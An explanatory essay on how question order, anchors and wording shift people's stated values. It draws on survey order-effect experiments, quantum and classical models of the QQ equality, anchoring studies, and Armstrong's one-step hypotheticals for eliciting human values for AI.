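# How question order, anchors and the questioner shape the values people state

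## What does it mean to ask someone a sequence of hypotheticals?

*Elicitation* means asking people questions to find out what they want or value. Pollsters elicit opinions on policy, and economists elicit prices for things that no market sells, such as a clean river. Researchers who want AI systems to act on human values have proposed eliciting those values by asking people large numbers of questions. Many such questions are *hypotheticals*, meaning they are about what a person would choose or judge in an imagined situation. The answers depend on the person, but also partly on what the questioner asked earlier, which numbers came up, and how the questions were worded.

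An invented interview shows the difficulty on a small scale. A pollster has three questions about privacy and safety for a woman called Ruth:

- After a bomb attack on a railway station, would you let the police read a suspect's private messages?
- If a city employee used phone-location records to follow his former wife, would you accept that as a price of having the records?
- Would you let your city store the movements of every phone for a month, for the police to search after a violent crime?

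Ruth says yes to reading the bomber's messages and no to the prying employee. She is still thinking about the employee when the pollster asks about storing the movements of every phone, and she says no. If the pollster swaps only the first two questions, Ruth condemns the employee first and then considers the bomb. With the bomb fresh in her mind, she says yes to storing the phone data.

Ruth's last answer is her *stated value*, which may differ from whatever she valued before anyone asked. The *questioning path* is the set of questions she was asked, including their order and wording. Someone who sees only her last answer can't tell how much of it came from Ruth and how much from the path.

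### Four ways to affect an answer

In Ruth's interview the pollster changed only the order of the questions, and the change in her last answer is an *order effect*, a difference in answers to the same question caused by what came before it. Suppose the pollster now mentions a city that keeps such records for two years, then asks Ruth how many days her own city should keep them. The two years may act as an *anchor*, a figure or case that a person meets before answering and that pulls the answer towards it. Wording can also affect answers, since "store the movements of every phone" and "keep a safety log" can describe the same scheme. A *leading question* goes further by suggesting or presupposing one of the answers. Leaving a question out can matter too. If the pollster drops the one about the prying employee, Ruth may never think of misuse, and a critic who reads the remaining questions one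 by one will find nothing wrong with any of them.

If such choices shift stated values in a particular direction, that is *steering*, whether or not anyone intends it.

Real cases tend to mix these routes. In an episode of the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, a senior civil servant explains how to get opposite poll results on bringing back national service. *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters* describes how the polling company Ipsos tried his questions on 2,158 adults in Great Britain in February 2024. Half the sample first answered four questions about youth unemployment, teenage crime, school discipline and young people's wish for leadership. The other half answered four about the danger of war, the spread of weapons, teaching young people to kill and forcing them to take up arms. Ipsos then asked both groups about national service. In the first group, 45%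 supported bringing it back and 38% opposed it, while in the second, 34% supported it and 48% opposed it, according to the results reprinted in *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (Brody, 2024).

The two halves were asked different questions, so the gap isn't an order effect, though it looks like one. Even the last question used "favour" for one half and "oppose" for the other, and as Brody concedes, a person who declines to oppose a policy need not favour it. The choice of questions and the wording of the last one both contributed to the 11-point gap between 45% and 34%, and we can't tell from the poll how much each contributed.

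Brody, a mathematician, draws a larger conclusion from the figures. By the law of total probability, the share who say yes to national service should come out the same whichever set of earlier answers one averages over:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_i P(\text{yes} \mid a_i)\,P(a_i) = \sum_j P(\text{yes} \mid b_j)\,P(b_j)$$

Here the $a_i$ are the possible patterns of answers to the first four questions on one path, and the $b_j$ are those on the other. (Brody counts 12 patterns on each path. Four questions with three possible answers each make 81 patterns, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The poll gives 0.45 on one side and 0.34 on the other, and Brody infers that classical probability cannot model the data. He then tries the mathematics of quantum theory and finds that its standard version does not fit either.

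The figures may have a simpler explanation. The equation holds if each respondent arrives with a settled answer about national service and the earlier questions don't change it. If answering four questions about war changes the answer to the fifth, the two halves of the sample end up with different distributions, which is consistent with ordinary probability. Sampling error and the change of wording aside, the figures are evidence against the assumption that respondents arrive with settled answers.

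### From question to answer

Survey researchers have a standard account of how people answer questions, which helps identify where in the process each kind of influence acts. In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) divide the process into four stages: the respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgement from them, and reports an answer.

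Each stage can go wrong even when the question is about a simple fact. In *Background Papers*, by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, Tourangeau gives the example of asking people whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. Some people take that to mean the last fourteen days, and others take it to mean this calendar week and the one before. People may remember two similar visits as one. A visit that upset the patient may seem more recent than it was. Even a patient who remembers everything correctly may be too embarrassed to report a visit, or may be unsure whether a telephone call counts.

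The wording of a question first affects how people understand it, and earlier questions can do the same when the topic is obscure. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, a measure before the United States Congress that hardly anyone had heard of. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions, apparently because respondents took it for an anti-inflation law. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the wording explained the issue.

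The order and selection of questions also affect which beliefs people retrieve. In the seconds a survey allows, people recall only a sample of what they believe about abortion or policing, and whatever they thought about recently is more likely to be in it. People who had answered four questions on women's rights gave more support to legal abortion than people who had answered four on traditional values, and a group with neutral questions fell in between. Tourangeau and Rasinski expect this to happen mainly to people with mixed views, because someone whose beliefs all favor one side will recall much the same sample whatever came before. Ruth is vulnerable to this because she cares about both bombs and prying employees. Telling her to think harder may not help. If the earlier questions have biased her sample, a little more thought may only bring up similar beliefs, although an exhaustive search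 of her beliefs should eventually settle her answer.

Anchors mostly affect the judging stage, when a person needs something to compare the case with. The comparison can also push an answer away from the anchor. In an experiment by Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger that the 1988 review describes, people who had recalled happy past events rated their present lives as less happy than did people who had recalled unhappy ones.

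When reporting a judgement, the respondent fits it to the options on offer and may edit it. After saying yes to the police twice, Ruth may say yes a third time to avoid contradicting herself, or she may say no so that the pollster does not take her for an extremist. These motives push her answer in opposite directions, which is one reason the effect of a given path is hard to predict. Tourangeau and Rasinski found such a reversal when a block of questions about the government's duty to provide hospitals and roads lowered support for welfare spending in the question that came just after it.

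The model is a simplification. Tourangeau noted from the start that respondents sometimes settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished the sentence. According to Schaeffer and Presser, in *The Science of Asking Questions*, rival models differ in how many stages they count, but most include understanding, retrieving or constructing an answer, and reporting it. The word "constructing" allows for the possibility that the respondent had no answer ready to retrieve. Looking back after three decades, Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judged that the model still produces useful research but neglects motivation and the social side of an interview.

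### Why ask so many questions

Because each question can affect the answer to the next, a single question may be enough for a narrow purpose, but learning a person's values in general takes many. The most direct case for long sequences comes from work on AI. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) starts from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules. Values are entangled with facts about the world, they vary between cultures and situations, and people often judge a case confidently without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. The paper therefore proposes asking people a large number of questions about whether one action or outcome is better than another, and training a model of their judgements on the answers. The questions change as the AI system learns to do new things, because the model is only as good as the cases it has to generalise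 from. The paper also warns that different ways of asking will interact differently with human biases.

*Government Surveillance* (2013), a Pew Research Center survey, illustrates how conditional a single value can be. Pew asked 2,002 American adults whether they would favour the government collecting data on communications, and varied the description of the programme. Support was 12 points higher when the description mentioned court approval and 9 points higher when it mentioned anti-terrorism efforts. It was also higher when the government collected only data such as times and phone numbers, not the contents of calls or emails. Support was 41% with all three features in place and 16% with none. Pew presents this as an experiment on wording, which it partly is, but a programme that needs a court's approval also differs in substance from one that does not. A person who supports only the former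 is not being fickle, and a questioner has to ask her about both to learn that she draws this distinction.

The number of cases grows quickly. Three features with two versions each make eight programmes, and ten such features would make 1,024. No respondent will sit through them all, so somebody has to choose, and the choice may come from an *adaptive elicitor*, a person or program that picks each question in the light of the answers so far. (Programs that interview people in this way are already in use.)

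Many of the cases that matter most have never happened, or happen so rarely that hardly anyone has faced them, so people can only be asked about them hypothetically. But their answers may not show how they would judge a real case. In every version of Pew's experiment, which asked "Would you favor or oppose", opponents outnumbered supporters. When a separate Pew survey asked whether people approved of the collection the government was actually carrying out, 50% approved and 44% did not. The surveys differed in other wording too, so the comparison is loose, but Pew takes it as a sign that people respond differently to something a government might do than to something it is already doing.

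### Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has tried to define a person's preferences in a way that accounts for how questions affect people. He starts *One-step hypothetical preferences* from the premise that we have hardly any of our preferences in mind at any given moment. While he writes, he is thinking about how to explain his idea, and his politics and taste in music are "accessible but not accessed", though a friend's question would bring them to mind at once.

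Armstrong pictures a preference as a comparison inside a mental model. The person imagines a situation whose features could vary, and a judgement $J(A, B)$ ranks one set of possibilities against another. Its sign gives the direction of the preference, its size gives the strength, and swapping the two sets reverses the sign: $J(B, A) = -J(A, B)$. Most pairs have no judgement because the person has never compared them. Armstrong uses *hypothetical* to mean any short intervention that would cause the person to call up such a model and judge within it. This is broader than the usual sense, since an email or something on a television in the background would count, and the person need not answer aloud.

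Now collect all the short interventions that someone could make, and pair each with the model and judgement it would evoke. If $h$ is an intervention and $M$ the model it brings to mind, this gives a map

$$f(h) = (M, J)$$

and the map is what Armstrong wants an AI to estimate. Since a person may be tired or busy at any one moment, he widens the window to perhaps a week, with a condition: each intervention must be the first in that period. So $f(h)$ is always the reaction of someone whom the questioner has not yet touched. He also wants the interventions short. Both restrictions have the same purpose, which is to keep the AI from changing the person's values when it should be reflecting them.

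Of the four kinds of influence, the definition removes order effects within the period, because the map records each answer as if no other question had come before it. It also removes selection, because the map contains every question. Wording still matters, as does any anchor inside the question, so two phrasings of one issue are separate entries and may disagree. Armstrong accepts this and leaves contradictions to be sorted out afterwards. Nobody could observe the whole map, because a second question asked in the same week would no longer be free of earlier questions.

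Armstrong also distinguishes *zero-step hypotheticals*, ordinary questions that people can more or less already answer, from *one-step hypotheticals*, which present a short, novel case. One such case is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them today. He calls this a minimal version of "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The one-step version gives people one new problem without assuming they are any wiser. A follow-up post, *Simple and composite partial preferences*, narrows the focus to a single model and a single comparison. For example, when asked about trading lives for a holy relic, one person may think only that no object of sentimental value is worth a life, while another may think only that millions have worshipped it.

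A reader asked Armstrong whether such questions uncover hidden preferences or force people to make a choice that they then defend to stay consistent. He answered that they do a bit of both. He expects one-step answers to contradict one another more than zero-step answers do, but not at random, so the pattern of contradictions is informative. It did not trouble him that people might defend a forced choice later, because he does not intend anyone to put all these questions to a real person. His definition therefore avoids the problem, but interviewers still face it because they do have to question real people. Another commenter doubted the formalism because someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and the orange tomorrow. Someone replied that preferences can be conditional on circumstances. This answers the objection to the formula, although, as the commenter pointed out, it is easy to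 leave out a condition without noticing.

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone what they would pay for a small violin, at many times and in many phrasings, each time as if for the first time. The prices vary widely around a mean of about 5.5 (he gives no currency). They differ between morning, midday and evening, and also depend on whether the question includes the accurate remark that the violin is handmade. The mean is therefore only one candidate for the "true" price. Giving the evening answers more weight, because there are fewer of them, would raise the figure a little. One could also ask which of the morning, midday and evening selves best represents the person, or whether their liking for handmade things is settled or temporary. Armstrong would let the person's own views about their preferences guide these decisions.

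In practice, he says, the questioner gets one price, perhaps two, before the person's attitude to the violin changes and further answers become "tainted". A commenter wondered whether the early answers are the tainted ones, since people usually trust an opinion more after thinking it over. Which answer should count is a separate dispute, but on either view the questioner can't get the scatter that made the patterns visible without a model of the person's brain good enough to simulate the missing replies.

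Armstrong gets around this by using patterns observed elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that long observation shows a man pricing all sorts of objects 20% higher in the evening and 10% higher when he hears the word "handmade". One evening he offers 6.6 for a violin described as handmade. Dividing by 1.2 and then by 1.1 gives 5, an estimate of what he would have offered at another hour for a violin without the label. The correction assumes, as Armstrong states openly, that people do not value each object from scratch, with its own independent quirks. If the word "handmade" raises the man's prices for chairs and bowls but not for violins, dividing by 1.1 makes the estimate less accurate.

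## How much do earlier questions change later answers?

Armstrong's way of correcting an answer requires an estimate of how far each circumstance moves it. For question order, pollsters have gathered such estimates since the 1940s with the *split-ballot experiment*. They randomly divide a sample into two halves and ask each half the same questions in a different order (or with different wording). Because the split is random, the halves should hold much the same views, so a gap larger than sampling error must come from the questionnaire. Nobody answers in both orders, so the method measures only the net change across the group. A shift of ten points could mean that the order changed the answers of ten people in a hundred, or that it moved thirty one way and twenty the other.

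The best-known result dates from 1948, as Stark, Silber and colleagues recount in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (2018). Americans were asked whether the United States should admit Communist reporters to send news to their home countries. When this question came first, 37% said yes. The figure was 73% when it came after a question about whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters.

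Few order effects come near 36 points. This one was considerably smaller when researchers repeated the experiment in 1980. In 2014 Klein and colleagues reported that they had repeated it in 36 samples, replacing "communist countries" with North Korea or another country. The effect was statistically significant in only 36% of the samples, though it was clear in the pooled data. Most of the samples had fewer than 150 people, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably.

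### Treating both sides alike

Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues repeated two other classic American experiments with 25,640 respondents in 14 random population samples from 12 countries. One experiment asked separately whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money to help elect or defeat political candidates. The other asked separately about legal abortion for a married woman who does not want any more children and for a woman whose baby has a strong chance of a serious defect.

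The table shows the percentage who said yes to each question when it came first in its pair and when it came second. Three samples were not asked the contributions questions because the survey had no room for them.

| Sample | Businesses may contribute | Unions may contribute | Abortion, no more children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original US surveys (1947 and 1979) | 13.3 → 23.6 | 23.2 → 16.3 | 60.7 → 48.1 |
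| United States (Gallup) | 37.0 → 43.1 | 43.4 → 37.8 | 65.0 → 54.8 |
| United States (TESS) | – | – | 56.3 → 50.8 |
| Canada | 17.5 → 23.4 | 24.1 → 18.7 | 80.1 → 72.1 |
| Netherlands | 9.0 → 13.2 | 13.6 → 14.6 | 72.7 → 60.8 |
| United Kingdom | 19.8 → 25.0 | 27.8 → 25.8 | 76.8 → 64.1 |
| Denmark | 46.1 → 47.8 | 33.0 → 38.2 | 91.5 → 81.6 |
| Taiwan | 20.7 → 19.3 | 9.8 → 15.0 | 77.3 → 66.3 |
| Iceland | 8.6 → 12.9 | 4.3 → 4.2 | 86.2 → 75.8 |
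| Germany (German Internet Panel) | 14.2 → 11.7 | 13.1 → 12.8 | 80.2 → 59.6 |
| Germany (GESIS) | 12.2 → 11.4 | 11.2 → 12.9 | 77.7 → 56.9 |
| Norway | 20.6 → 23.4 | 25.0 → 22.8 | 85.9 → 75.2 |
| Sweden | 20.1 → 23.0 | 19.6 → 21.1 | 93.4 → 90.0 |
| Portugal | – | – | 66.4 → 52.0 |
| Japan | – | – | 41.2 → 42.9 |

In the 1947 row, 23.2% of the respondents who were asked about unions first would let unions contribute, and 23.6% then said the same of businesses. Of those who were asked about businesses first, 13.3% would let businesses contribute, and 16.3% then said the same of unions. Each half treated the two sides almost alike, but the first question set the level of support. Schuman and Ludwig, who published these figures in 1983, attributed the pattern to a *norm of evenhandedness*. In their account, unions and businesses are old opponents, so a person who has just granted a right to one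 feels that fairness requires granting it to the other. The same norm would explain the answers about reporters.

According to Stark and colleagues, the fairness norm can produce an order effect only if respondents accept it, prefer one side to the other, and don't think of fairness until they hear the second question. Someone who thinks of it from the start will give both sides the same answer, whichever side they are asked about first.

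The condition about preference held up well. In the two German samples, Norway and Sweden, people supported contributions from unions and businesses about equally when each question came first, and changing the order made no significant difference. In the other seven samples people favoured one side, and six of the seven showed the expected effect. Where businesses were less popular (the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom), support for them was about 4 to 6 points higher when their question came second, roughly half the gain of 1947. (The article puts the American gain at 5.1 points, but its two percentages are 6.1 apart.) In Denmark and Taiwan, where unions were less popular, support for unions rose by 5.2 points. Iceland was the exception. People there favoured businesses, but support for unions didn't change and support for businesses rose. The more popular side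 lost support only in the United States and Canada, so people elsewhere seem to have been more willing to extend a right than to withdraw one.

Stark and colleagues did not find that education protects people from the order effect, although the condition about when people think of fairness suggests it should, if more educated respondents are more likely to think of fairness unprompted. Of 44 tests for an influence of education in the contributions experiment, two were significant, about as many as chance would produce. In the abortion experiment, three of 56 were significant, although the pooled data suggested a slightly weaker effect among more educated respondents. An earlier analysis of four evenhandedness experiments had found larger effects among less educated people, and nobody has explained the disagreement.

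### Subtraction, contrast and assimilation

Evenhandedness can't explain the abortion results, because the second answer moves away from the first. In 1979, support for abortion when a woman wants no more children fell by 12.6 points when that question came after one about a birth defect. It also fell in 13 of the 14 new samples, by 3.4 points in Sweden to about 21 in Germany, though the 5.5-point drop in the smaller American sample was only marginally significant. Japan showed no effect, but the Japanese questionnaire asked whether abortion would be "OK", not whether it should be legal, and Japan was the only country where all the interviews were face to face.

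One explanation is *subtraction*. Respondents who are first asked about a woman who wants no more children may count a likely birth defect among her possible reasons. Those who have just answered a question about birth defects infer that the new question concerns other reasons, because people don't normally ask the same thing twice. They exclude the birth defect and find the remaining reasons less persuasive. On this account, the question order doesn't change respondents' values, and the two halves of the sample are accurately answering different questions.

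*Perceptual contrast* changes people's judgement but not the meaning of the question. A wish for no more children seems a weaker reason next to a serious birth defect than it does by itself, much as a medium weight feels light to someone who has just put down a heavy one.

Several findings count against the subtraction explanation. When Bishop and colleagues asked people in 1985 why they favoured or opposed abortion for the woman who wants no more children, nobody mentioned birth defects. Subtraction should also produce larger effects among educated people, because it takes some mental work, and in collectivist cultures, where people more strongly endorse the rule of conversation it relies on. The sizes of the effects followed neither pattern, but these two predictions are indirect, so their failure is not decisive.

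The Scandinavian results are hard to reconcile with either account, since both require the birth defect to be the better reason. In Denmark, when each question was asked first, 91.5% accepted abortion for a woman who wants no more children and 91.4% accepted it for a likely birth defect, yet order still made a difference of 9.9 points. Stark and colleagues suggest that contrast could still explain this, because people who answer yes to both questions may find one reason much stronger. But effects were no larger in countries where acceptance of the two reasons differed more, which contrast does not obviously explain.

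The effect also runs in only one direction. Support for abortion after a likely birth defect stayed the same in 1979 whichever question came first, and in the new samples only Norway's changed significantly, rising by 3.5 points when the question came second. Subtraction explains this easily, because the birth-defect question gives a single reason and there is nothing to subtract from it. Contrast predicts a rise, since a strong reason should look stronger after a weak one. Support has little room to rise in countries where nine in ten already say yes, but in Japan only two thirds did, and support there did not change. Tourangeau and Rasinski's account suggests another possibility, that an earlier question has little effect if most people's beliefs about serious birth defects point the same way. The one-sidedness is therefore the best evidence for subtraction, but the mechanism remains unsettled.

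In *assimilation*, the later answer moves towards the earlier one. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 78% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, rising to 88% among those who had just judged George W. Bush's performance as president. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) analyses a Gallup poll from September 1997 that asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Clinton got 50% when he came first and 57% after Gore. Gore got 68% when he came first and 60% after Clinton. The gap between them was 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second.

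It is hard to predict whether a pair of questions will produce assimilation or contrast. Gallup had asked the same question in 1995 about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, who were party colleagues like Clinton and Gore, but the gap between them was wider when each man came second than when each came first. Among people who answered yes or no, trust in Dole rose from 69% when he came first to 71% when he came second, while trust in Gingrich fell from 48% to 41%.

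Order effects also occur in moral dilemmas, but in ordinary questionnaires they seem fairly rare and appear mostly between neighbouring questions on the same or a very similar topic. Even then, they may not appear. In *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and the order of the questions did not change the answers.

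How much an order effect matters depends on how the answers will be used. In Stark and colleagues' data, countries' results under the two question orders correlated at between 0.91 and 0.99, so a researcher comparing countries would reach nearly the same conclusions from either order. But someone who wants to know how many Germans accept abortion for a woman who wants no more children would get 78% or 57%, depending on the order, and randomising the order only produces a figure in between.

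### A regularity across 70 surveys

Although the effects run in different directions, they appear to obey a common rule. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested it on 70 national surveys in the United States, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants. For two yes-or-no questions $A$ and $B$, asked one straight after the other, the *QQ equality* ("quantum question") holds that the share of people who answer both alike is the same in either order:

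$$P_{AB}(\text{yes, yes}) + P_{AB}(\text{no, no}) = P_{BA}(\text{yes, yes}) + P_{BA}(\text{no, no})$$

The subscript gives the order of the questions. For the Clinton and Gore poll, Wang and Busemeyer count only the people who answered yes or no to both questions, so the levels of trust are somewhat higher than those above.

| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
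| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |

When the question about Clinton came first, 48.99% of respondents said yes for both men and 28.86% said no for both, so 77.85% gave the same answer twice. When the question about Gore came first, 56.25% said yes for both and 21.30% said no for both, a total of 77.55%. The totals differ by only 0.3 points, although trust in Gore was 9.5 points lower when he came second. They are so close because asking about Gore first raised the share who said yes twice by about 7 points and lowered the share who said no twice by a similar amount.

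A match this close is partly luck. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of five points, so the case for the equality rests on the whole collection of surveys. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) plotted the change in one kind of mixed answer (yes then no) against the change in the other for all 70 surveys. The equality requires the points to lie on a line through zero with a slope of −1, and they lie close to it, with a correlation of −0.82. However, surveys with hardly any order effect satisfy the equality trivially, because there is hardly any change to cancel. The total order effect, measured by adding up the changes in a pair of cells, is about 0.15 for Clinton and Gore and exceeds 0.1 in only 17 of 72 data sets (the 70 surveys and two laboratory experiments).

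### The quantum model

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum theory before testing it on the 70 surveys. They borrow a way of calculating probabilities in which the order of measurements matters, but do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

One way to model a person's view is as an arrow of length one. Each question has two perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no, and the axes for different questions are at different angles. The chance of a yes is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the yes axis. After the person answers, the arrow moves to the axis for that answer and starts the next question from there.

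In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the chance of a yes is 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore when each is asked about first. The two yes axes are 45 degrees apart, so after either answer about Clinton, the arrow lies at 45 degrees to both of Gore's axes, and the chance of a yes for Gore drops to 0.50. The chance for Clinton after a question about Gore is also 0.50, so the gap between the two men disappears when each is asked about second.

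In this flat picture the equality is easy to see. If the yes axes are an angle $\theta$ apart, a person repeats the first answer with probability $\cos^2\theta$, and the angle is the same from either side. The proof for any number of dimensions is short. Let $A$ stand for the operation that casts the arrow's shadow on the yes region for the first question, and $1-A$ for the no region, and likewise for $B$. Since the shadow of a shadow is the same shadow, $A^2 = A$. The expression that gives the probability of answering alike when $A$ comes first is then

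$$ABA + (1-A)(1-B)(1-A) = 1 - A - B + AB + BA$$

Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the equality holds for every arrow and every pair of questions, without adjusting any number to fit the data. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) confirms that all projection models of this kind satisfy it.

The Clinton and Gore poll contradicts the flat picture, which requires a yes to Gore after a yes to Clinton to be exactly as likely as a yes to Clinton after a yes to Gore. From the table, the first probability is 92% and the second is 74%. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derives a stricter test for the simplest quantum models and shows that data can satisfy the QQ equality but fail this test. Defenders of the quantum approach therefore need models with more dimensions, which still imply the equality but are harder to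 refute in other ways.

The equality can also fail. In 1999 Gallup asked whether Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, two baseball players involved in gambling scandals, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. When Rose came first, 66% of respondents gave the same answer for both players, compared with 81% when Jackson came first. Wang and Busemeyer point out that the interviewers read background information before each question, whereas the derivation assumes that only the previous answer changes the person's state. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that one could count the background as part of a longer question, in which case the equality should still hold. A poll that asked about the same players with and without the background would test Wang and Busemeyer's explanation.

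### Classical models with the same result

Wang and Busemeyer accept that ordinary probability can describe any order effect by treating "A came first" as one more event, but they object that such a description doesn't require the equality to hold. Some classical models do require it. In reply to the quantum claim, Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder proposed a class of these, called "repeat-choice" models, in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*.

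A toy example with invented numbers shows how repeated answers could produce the equality without any quantum mathematics. Suppose that of 100 people, 75 would answer alike about Clinton and Gore, 20 would trust only Gore and 5 would trust only Clinton. Suppose also that one person in five repeats their first answer to the second question. Five of the 25 people with differing views then answer alike, which brings the total answering alike to 80 in either order. But when Clinton comes first, four people who trust only Gore repeat their no and one who trusts only Clinton repeats a yes, so Gore loses three points. When Gore comes first, Clinton gains three. A person following the norm of evenhandedness would repeat answers this way, so the norm could be what produces the equality. The example covers only assimilation. For contrast, some people would have to answer the second question with the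 opposite of their first answer.

Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, start from memory. In their model a person judges a statement by drawing a random sample of memories and counting those that support it, with occasional miscounts. Memories that supported a yes to question $B$ stay active for a moment and are likelier to turn up in the sample for question $A$. If $s$ is the strength of this priming, the change in support for $A$ when it follows $B$ is

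$$P_{BA}(A) - P(A) = s\,P(B)\,[P(A \mid B) - P(A)]$$

The model predicts that support for $A$ will rise when the two statements tend to go together and fall when they tend to exclude each other. It also implies the QQ equality. The quantum model does not predict the direction of the effect, because it has to estimate the similarity of the questions from the order effect itself. Predicted and observed effects correlated at 0.41 across all the surveys, and at 0.71 in the 17 surveys with the largest effects. Some of that correlation arises because the predicted and observed effects are both calculated from the same measured level of support for $A$.

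The model also implies that coming second changes the answers to both questions in the same direction and by the same amount. This fits a 1996 Gallup poll on racial hostility, in which the share of people who thought that many or almost all white people dislike black people, and the share who thought the reverse, each rose by 10 to 12 points when that question came second. But it doesn't fit the Clinton and Gore poll. People who trusted Clinton also tended to trust Gore, so the model predicts that trust in both men should have risen, but trust in Gore fell by more than chance can plausibly explain. The equality therefore can't decide between quantum and classical accounts, and neither of the two fully worked-out models predicts every effect.

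The equality applies to two consecutive questions, and according to Costello and Watts it does not appear to hold when other questions come between them. Researchers disagree about whether quantum theory can handle even a third question. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues argued in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) that people usually repeat their answer when a question is asked again after another one, and that standard quantum theory can't account for both this and order effects. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017), Busemeyer and Wang asked 325 participants question A, then B, then A again on 12 sets of issues. They reported support for the quantum prediction that the intervening question makes the second answer to A uncertain. A split-ballot experiment usually compares only two of the more than two quintillion possible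 orders of twenty questions.

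## How much does a starting figure change a stated value?

Many questions about values ask for an amount, such as how much a person would pay for a cleaner river or how long a city should keep phone records. Because the answers are numbers, researchers can measure *anchoring*, the tendency of answers to move toward an earlier figure, more exactly than they can measure a change from no to yes.

The standard examples of anchoring concern facts. In a 1995 study, Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people to estimate the length of the Mississippi River (described in Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019, *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*). People who were first asked whether it was longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles, while those first asked about 2,000 miles gave a median of 1,500. The river is 2,320 miles long, so anyone can check how far off each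 group was. Nobody can look up what a bottle of wine is worth to a particular person, so an anchor's effect on a stated price is much harder to spot.

### Why a figure attracts the answer

Tversky and Kahneman, whose 1974 article made anchoring famous, explained it as *insufficient adjustment*. People start from the figure and move away from it only until they reach an answer they find plausible. If Ruth thinks anything from $10 to $30 would be a reasonable price for the wine, she will come down from an anchor of $80 and stop at $30, or go up from an anchor of $2 and stop at $10.

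If this is right, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four experiments with 898 participants, and could not confirm it. They would discard this version of the model but still expect the best future theory of anchoring to involve some kind of adjustment.

Another explanation is *selective retrieval*. To decide whether the wine could be worth $80, Ruth looks for reasons why it might be, and those reasons are still in her mind when she names her own price. In an experiment that Mussweiler and Strack published in 2000, people considered whether the average German car cost more or less than a given figure. They recognised words such as "Mercedes" faster than words such as "Golf" after a figure of 40,000 marks, and more slowly after 20,000 marks. Tourangeau and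 Rasinski explained many order effects in a similar way. However, Harris and colleagues reported failing to replicate a key result of the selective-retrieval theory in 2019.

Ruth may also treat the figure as a hint. People usually have a reason for mentioning a number, so she may take $80 as a sign of what such wines cost. Her answer then changes because her beliefs about the wine have changed, which is sensible if the figure was informative. If this explanation is right, a figure she knows to be random should have no effect.

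*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* compared such predictions in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants. Anchoring was stronger when people had another mental task to do at the same time, as expected if adjustment takes effort. It was weaker when the figure carried less information about the answer, which is consistent with the hint account. The paper concludes that the overall pattern fits adjustment better than selective retrieval, but an account based on noise in people's judgements fits as well as adjustment does. More than one process may be involved, and how to interpret Ruth's answer depends on which process produced it. If she adjusted too little, her answer is one end of a range she would accept, but if she took the figure as a hint, her answer reflects a belief about prices that the questioner gave her.

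### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether a meaningless number could affect what people would pay for ordinary goods. They showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, so that 34 became $34, and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product.

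The students had a reason to answer truthfully because some of the choices were real. The experiment used a procedure in which a random draw sets a price, and the participant buys the product at that price if their stated maximum is higher. Participants risk paying more than the product is worth to them if they overstate their maximum, and missing a bargain if they understate it.

Even so, students with higher digits offered more for all six products. The correlation between the digits and the price offered ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered 3.5 times as much for the keyboard as the 20% with the lowest, and 2.2 times as much for the chocolates.

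In further experiments, Ariely and colleagues asked people how much money they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise through headphones. People don't know a market price for this, but they can hear a sample first and judge how bad it is. The anchors affected these prices too, even in an auction where the three lowest bidders had to listen and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Anchoring also appeared in another experiment, where people compared the noise with a different experience and no money was involved.

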